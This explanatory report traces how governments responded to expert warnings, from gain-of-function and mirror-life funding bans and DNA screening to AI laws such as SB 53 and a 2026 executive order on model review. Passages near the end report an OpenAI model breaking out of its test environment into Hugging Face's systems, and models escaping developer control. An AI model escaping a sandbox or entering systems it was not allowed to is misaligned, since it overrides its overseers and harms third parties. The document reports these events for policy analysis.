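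Within weeks their opponents, including the virologists Vincent Racaniello and Paul Duprex, formed a group called Scientists for Science, which attracted more than 200 signatures. Its members were confident that laboratories could do the research safely under existing rules. They also doubted that anyone could weigh its benefits accurately, because useful results often arrive unexpectedly and years later.

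That December, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, published an estimate of the risk. They used US records to estimate a 0.2% chance that someone in a given high-containment laboratory would catch a germ there in a given year. They put the chance that an infection with a newly contagious flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplied together, these figures give a chance of a pandemic of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Since a flu pandemic could kill many millions, they calculated an average toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

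Fouchier replied that the records came from laboratories with far fewer precautions than his. After allowing for his laboratory's equipment, training and vaccinations, he estimated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He multiplied many small chances of failure as if they were unrelated, but a tired or careless worker can defeat several precautions at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has a different weakness, because they used average laboratories to estimate the risk at an unusually careful one.

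The Cambridge group had met soon after three safety lapses at federal laboratories became known, none of which made anyone ill. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax bacteria. In early July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 11 July, three days before the group met, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent H5N1 to another federal laboratory in a sample that should have contained a milder virus.

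On 17 October the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily, and it ordered an assessment of the risks and benefits.

Officials presented the pause as part of their response to the accidents. Critics of gain-of-function research had been making their case since 2011 without getting a pause, so the accidents probably explain why the government acted that autumn, but not why it chose the measures it did. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. They came from poor handling, storage and record-keeping, and the government had already responded by closing laboratories, stopping shipments and ordering a search of freezers. Officials reacting only to the accidents could have stopped there,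 but they also halted the research the petitioners had singled out and ordered the assessment they had asked for.

The petition may have mattered less than this suggests, since Lipsitch and others had made the same argument in journals before July. But somebody had to connect the smallpox vials with flu experiments, and the Cambridge group's statement did so while the accidents were still in the news. The dispute over the size of the risk came too late to affect the decision to pause, because Lipsitch and Inglesby published their figures two months later.

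The Cambridge group had won a pause and an assessment, which a consulting firm delivered in more than 1,000 pages. In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a review framework and ended the pause after three years, so the experiments the Cambridge group objected to could go ahead. Under the framework, a departmental committee had to examine any proposal likely to produce an enhanced pandemic virus before the NIH could fund it. The committee examined only a handful of projects over the next five years and did not publish its reasoning. It approved new work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups. The public learned of these approvals from a news report in 2019.

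### COVID-19 and the order of May 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic turned a specialists' argument about gain-of-function research into a partisan one. The pandemic began in Wuhan, where a Chinese laboratory had used US money to study bat coronaviruses. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory, and others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The question remains unsettled, but it gave members of Congress a reason to care about the research, which a petition had never done.

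The Biden administration issued new rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. The pandemic and concern about the Wuhan studies spurred the change, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The rules merged separate policies on dual-use research and pandemic viruses and would require special review for more experiments. They were narrower than a 2023 proposal that many scientists had disliked. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

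The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required officials to replace them within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was written, and ended funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern". A few weeks earlier, the White House had replaced the content of the government's COVID-19 website with an argument that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan.

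Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague. The 120 days passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". He had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go that August. Scientists who wanted strict limits therefore had some access to the drafting but could not make the White House finish it.

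### The funding ban of July 2026

The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The earlier policies let officials approve a risky experiment if they thought the benefits justified it and the laboratory was safe enough. The new policy bars agencies from funding any experiment that could seriously damage society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven effects.

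The seven effects are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, and most of them go back to the Fink report.

| Fink report (2004) | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of immunisation |
| Making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, or able to evade detection (two separate items) | Making it resistant to prevention or treatment, or able to evade detection |
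| Making it more virulent | Enhancing its harmful consequences, including by creating mirror organisms |
| Making it spread more easily | Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate |
| Changing which species it infects | Changing which species or tissues it infects |
| Making it usable as a weapon | No separate item |
| No equivalent | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it |
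| No equivalent | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

Scientists therefore wrote most of the definition, more than twenty years before the ban, but they meant it as a list of experiments to review, not to prohibit. The change from review to prohibition, and the rules on foreign countries, owe much more to the politics of COVID-19's origin than to the scientists' warnings. The clearest sign is that Trump ordered the 2024 policy replaced before it had taken effect, even though Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter oversight for over a decade, was largely content with it. If the White House had only wanted to do what the scientific critics asked, it could have let the 2024 rules start and added the public reporting that Lipsitch thought they lacked.

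Under the new policy, a researcher must state in writing whether a proposal might produce one of the effects. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five life scientists assess the risks and benefits. A single national review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation. The researcher's safety plan must remove the dangerous part of the experiment, because the policy does not accept containment as an alternative. Anyone who produces a prohibited effect unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to do so can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding.

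The policy does not draw a clear line between banned and reviewable work. It bans experiments that pose a "substantial risk" of a listed effect but does not define the phrase. Research that "could potentially" have the effect goes to the review body, and experts need only expect the effect with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy also states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote calls for officials to weigh the benefits of work that leads to medical countermeasures. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

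Other scientists opposed the policy outright. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended since 2025 would stay suspended for now. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If these projects are representative, the rule has so far restricted much research that the Cambridge group was not worried about.

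As of early December 2026, the policy is not yet fully in operation. The deadline for the national review body was 18 October, agencies had until 17 November to send guidance to research institutions, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Privately funded research is still largely outside the rules. Universities that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funds, but according to the policy, stopping all of it would require a new law.

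### Mirror life, a warning before any accident

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of most of them. All known organisms, for example, build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and have right-handed DNA. A "mirror bacterium", made entirely of the opposite forms, should function normally because its parts would still fit one another. Other organisms' defences might fail against it, because antibodies bind to molecules of a particular shape. Many antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria work the same way. Mirror bacteria could also feed on nutrients that have no handedness. If they escaped, they might infect people, animals and crops with little to stop them.

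Nobody has made a mirror organism. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that one was ten to thirty years away. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues set out the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They asked funders to promise not to support the creation of mirror life and scientists to pause work towards it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, points out that some of them had worked on creating it before they decided against it. Their request covered government grants, which they might once have applied for themselves. In 2019, for example, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a group that planned "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic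 mirror cells".

Scientists disagree more about the research that might lead to mirror organisms than about the organisms themselves. Mirror versions of single proteins could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ireland describes a dispute over the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The danger is also partly guesswork. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade the immune system is weaker. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants laboratories to test this with harmless components.

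Most official bodies have responded with discussion. The UK government (2025) published a note from an expert meeting on how to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms, which it said was not government policy. Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but governments do not have to follow the recommendation. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

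The United States went further by barring federal agencies from funding the "creation of mirror organisms", which a footnote to its July 2026 policy puts under the first of seven prohibited effects. For US federal money, this met the request the scientists had made to funders 19 months earlier. The 2024 warning is the most likely source of the footnote. The list in the 2025 order had not mentioned mirror bacteria, and the politics of COVID-19 cannot explain their addition, because nobody blames the pandemic on them. But the scientists' timing was lucky, because officials were already writing a funding ban and could add mirror organisms to it.

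The ban was also easy to adopt. The scientists behind the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, so officials had no known project to cancel. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, since containing it afterwards may be impossible. They note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. They want the United States to take two harder steps, seeking an understanding with China and renouncing mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. The footnote does neither, and Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against such research.

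### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Someone planning an attack could do the same. Since the mid-2000s, companies have used software to compare orders with the genomes of dangerous microbes. If an order matches, the company checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Screening was voluntary in the United States until 2024, when the White House made it a condition of federal research funding that researchers buy from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days.

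In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, AI executives and scientists asked Congress to make screening compulsory for every company and to require records of what each one sold. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with life scientists, former national security officials and makers of synthetic DNA. The NSCEB (2026), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, counted 69 signatures. Two Washington think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, quotes its warning that the "knowledge barriers" that had kept biological weapons from bad actors might "meaningfully erode" as AI improved.

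The AI executives knew what their own models could do, but they were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, which would cost them little. Several of the DNA companies, whose opposition would have been a greater obstacle, also signed, including Twist Bioscience. Careful companies pay for checks that their cheaper rivals can skip, so a rule for everyone would help them compete. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this industry support as one source of political momentum for screening, along with bipartisan agreement on national security and several biosecurity incidents.

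Much of that momentum existed before the letter. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a screening bill in February, and the organisers wrote the letter partly to help it pass. Three weeks after the letter appeared, Senator Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, quoted it in his own letter to the White House science office. On 31 August, members of the House introduced another bill, H.R. 10197, which Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists as still in committee. The letter may have encouraged them, but in May the NSCEB was already describing legislation as taking shape in both chambers.

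On 5 November the White House replaced the 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, explains the new rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that a federal standards agency has tested. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

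Trump ordered this policy 13 months before the June letter was signed, so the letter can't be credited with it, even though the policy came five months after the letter and covers the same subject. The policy also leaves out what the signatories most wanted. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Only Congress can require every supplier to screen, and by mid-November it had passed neither of the two pending bills. Both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

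## What did governments do after AI insiders' warnings of 2023 to 2025?

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned governments about the AI industry. In 2024, some AI company employees began asking for laws and protections that several of the companies resisted. In 2026, the heads of the same three companies asked Congress to regulate companies that make DNA.

### The hearing and the one-sentence statement

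On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He asked for safety standards, independent audits and a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

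Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much vaguer warning, a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the organisers published it to coincide with a meeting of US and EU officials in Sweden, where AI regulation was on the agenda.

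The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* did not ask governments to do anything in particular, and officials would have learned more about what to do next from Altman's testimony. The statement's organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. It succeeded in that aim, because it was soon ordinary for ministers to talk about extinction.

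### Which policies were already under way?

Four government initiatives followed within about five months. Three of them built on work that had started before the statement.

| Measure | What existed before 30 May 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments by seven US companies, July 2023 | White House officials had met the heads of four companies on 4 May | Never became binding |
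| US executive order, October 2023 | A White House statement of AI principles (2022) and a federal guide to managing AI risk (January 2023) | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | No public plan; the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it on 7 June | Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | A £100 million taskforce, announced in April | Still operating, as the AI Security Institute |

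The European Union had started even earlier. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and European Parliament committees approved rules for general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, before Altman's testimony and the statement.

The summit is the government response most likely to have depended on insiders' warnings. In March 2023, Sunak's government published plans for light regulation. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and their joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. He announced the summit two weeks later. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This order of events suggests that insiders affected British policy, but the private meeting came before the public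 statement and may have mattered more. Sunak also wanted Britain to play a leading part in a technology that ChatGPT had made famous, so he might have held a summit anyway.

In the United States, the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 included letting outsiders test their models before release and sharing information about risks with the government. President Biden's order of 30 October went further by requiring companies to tell the government about the training and safety tests of any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, which was more than any model then available had taken. Biden relied on a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, so he did not need a vote in Congress. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as civil rights, jobs and privacy, which officials had been working on since before the warnings.

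Altman had asked for licences, but Biden's executive order required only reports. A president can easily revoke a predecessor's order, and Trump revoked this one on his first day in office. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up alongside the order, continued under a new name.

Congress did not create the licensing agency. In May 2025 Altman himself told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous. The idea returned in September 2026, when Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By then AI models had escaped their developers' control in real incidents, so the draft is weak evidence that the 2023 testimony had a delayed effect.

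### Why did the "Right to Warn" letter go to companies?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

In the letter, the signers argued that AI companies held information about what their models could do and how well their precautions worked, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their contracts forbade them to speak. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and the risks the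 signers feared came mostly from activity that was legal.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that an employee had already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protected trade secrets;
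- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

In the letter, the signers do not explain why they addressed companies when their complaint was partly about government. They probably did so because the companies had written the contracts and could release people from them the same day, while a new law would take years. The signers asked for a channel for later warnings and did not propose a particular limit on AI.

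The contracts had become a scandal the month before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had left OpenAI without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it. By refusing, he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported on the exit agreements in mid-May. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise.

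OpenAI had therefore met much of the first request before the letter appeared, in response to press coverage. That coverage depended on people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The other requests had less immediate effect. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. It had announced the committee only a week earlier, and many of its members came from the existing board, as VentureBeat noted.

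The letter helped its signers reach legislators. One signer, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. By then the main dispute over AI law had moved to California.

### The veto of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. One of its sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, so people behind the extinction statement were now asking for a specific law. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to take reasonable care that the models did not cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and the state could sue developers who failed.

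OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Newsom to sign it. Many were contradicting their employers. They wrote about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, which a governor could picture more easily than human extinction. Their request was very clear, because Newsom only had to sign or veto the bill by the end of the month.

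Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message he accepted much of the warning, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that answered customers' questions. Supporters could reply that only the largest models were likely to have the abilities they feared. Newsom had also heard from opponents with more political weight than the employees. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, and AI companies were among the state's most important employers and taxpayers.

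### What SB 53 requires

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise him on AI rules. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, collect reports of incidents and make companies disclose more.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, covering whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added disclosure duties to it, and he credited the governor's group for the new provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

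| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
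| Largest penalties | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million for each violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks |

Under SB 53 each company decides what its own safety plan contains, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan. In an early dispute, in September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, if this is right, OpenAI may have broken the law.

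SB 53's whistleblower rules meet part of the second principle in the "Right to Warn" letter, because large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Employees can also report to the state's attorney general, and a contract cannot prevent this. But the law protects a warning about danger only if the possible harm is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify. An engineer who came across a danger outside their own job might not be protected.

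### Why did the narrower bill pass?

The same senator took both bills through the same legislature to the same governor, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The warnings about AI had also changed little in a year, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with what each bill required and who supported it.

SB 53 placed a much smaller and more predictable burden on the companies than SB 1047 would have. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them had already promised to publish safety plans for their most capable models, and SB 53 mainly made that promise a legal requirement. SB 1047 would have let the state decide after a disaster whether a company had been careful enough. Wiener also dropped a requirement in SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the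 bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom would also have found it awkward to reject the advice of experts he had chosen himself. This helped Wiener much as the MAUD Committee had helped Frisch and Peierls, because officials were hearing the case from a body they had set up. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, although OpenAI opposed it. The Senate had also rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July, which suggested that state regulation was politically safer than it had looked in 2024.

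The employees' letter deserves little direct credit for SB 53. It came after the legislature had passed SB 1047, and it did not prevent Newsom's veto. SB 1047 had more influence, because Newsom created his expert group in response to it. Without that bill, California would probably not have had a law like SB 53 by 2025.

An incident in 2026 made clearer what the companies had escaped in 2024. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or injury, which a break-in to a company's servers need not do.

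In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That one event had moved the company further than its own employees' arguments had in 2024. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

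SB 53 is still in force, but Congress could override it. The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate's September draft would also override state laws.

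### The federal whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the closest match in federal legislation to the "Right to Warn" letter. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would forbid employers to punish current or former staff or contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal, which addresses the signers' main complaint about existing law. Someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

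Senator Chuck Grassley justified the bill by citing the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that AI companies had allegedly used, so the OpenAI scandal and the people who exposed it probably influenced the text. The bill has not yet become law. The Senate sent it to the health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it there in July 2026 with no further activity. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. If the amendment fails, Grassley's bill will lapse with the present Congress, like the DNA screening bills.

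If it became law, Grassley's bill would protect people who go to their managers, a government agency or Congress, but it does not mention journalists or private safety organisations. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted staff to be able to go to independent experts and, if necessary, the public. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after finding that they had exchanged disappearing messages with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They replied that they had never shared its confidential information with outsiders. Twenty House Democrats asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Grassley's bill would not clearly have protected the three researchers for those messages.

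According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees had also warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Protection from dismissal might have made it safer for the two employees to tell a regulator, but it would not have made the executives listen.

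### Did talk of extinction serve the companies?

Some critics thought the warnings of 2023 helped the companies that gave them. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Fortune (2023), wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films. Time reported a similar objection to an earlier open letter, that talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from what AI companies were already doing. Others suspected a commercial motive, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable, and because a rich company can meet licensing rules more easily than a small competitor can.

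Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Biden's order partly supports him, because it dealt with discrimination and privacy as well as the most dangerous models. The charge of self-interest also fits some signatories poorly. Bengio was a university professor, Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose a fortune.

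The criticism fits the executives better, though not in its usual form. OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, which should have appealed to them if they wanted strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, since it exempted any model that was cheap to train. Their record is more consistent with a preference for warnings that committed them to nothing. Signing the statement on extinction placed no obligation on a company, and within two years Altman dropped the licensing agency, his one proposal that would have burdened OpenAI.

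## Did showing officials what AI models could do move them more than letters did?

The open letters of 2023 and 2024 mostly described dangers that officials could not yet examine. By 2026, AI companies had models that could find serious flaws in software and had made progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The US government responded to both within months, faster than to most letters, but did much of the work in secret.

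### Mythos and the bank executives

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. According to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), the company held back a broad release because the model might expose unknown vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to break into a computer system. Only a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, could use it.

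That same week, on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risk and protect their systems. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) notes that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, which made a quick meeting easier to arrange.

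Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, so officials had little reason to do it a favour, but they still took the danger seriously. Bessent said publicly that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks had better security than others (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The banks' concern then led some of President Trump's allies to propose ways to get such models to trusted security experts.

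### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

By May, officials had drafted an executive order that would let the government examine the most capable models before their release. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger that lead. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he cancelled after David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser, became involved, and that Trump was not keen on the order either.

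Trump signed a version of the AI executive order without ceremony on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days' access to their models, and also mentions industry complaints about overregulation. Axios's account of who pressed for each change relies on unnamed sources.

| Provision | Text signed on 2 June | Who pressed for it |
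|---|---|---|
| Early access | Up to 30 days, cut from 90 in the earlier outline | Sacks |
| Participation | Voluntary, though some people wanted it to be mandatory | Sacks |
| Models covered | Only those above a threshold of cyber capability | Sacks, who wanted the order limited to advanced models |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section on AI models authorises compulsory licences | Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council |

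It is unclear how much of this changed after 21 May. According to an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump had refused to sign, the largest cuts came before the cancellation, and he later accepted most of what he had turned down. Axios, however, describes the cancelled version as stricter.

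The final text is also weaker than a 30-day requirement. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may give the government access to a model for "up to" 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, so a company that offered two days would still comply. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

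Mythos was probably a major reason for the order. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI, and his administration had opposed regulating the industry ever since. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The new order also dealt with the kind of danger Mythos had revealed. It set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and its tests measured cyber abilities rather than, say, help with biological weapons.

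Without Mythos, a similar order might still have followed within months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with strong cyber abilities, in the same period, and Defense One reports that it added to concern in Washington. Anthropic's announcement therefore probably affected when the government acted more than whether it acted.

### Voluntary rules, kept secret

Officials had 60 days to design the framework for reviewing models. On 4 August they went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

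There are reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A company could use a published list of tests to train its model to pass them, and attackers might learn from it which abilities worried the NSA most. But the government could have published the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for asking a company to delay a release without revealing the tests.

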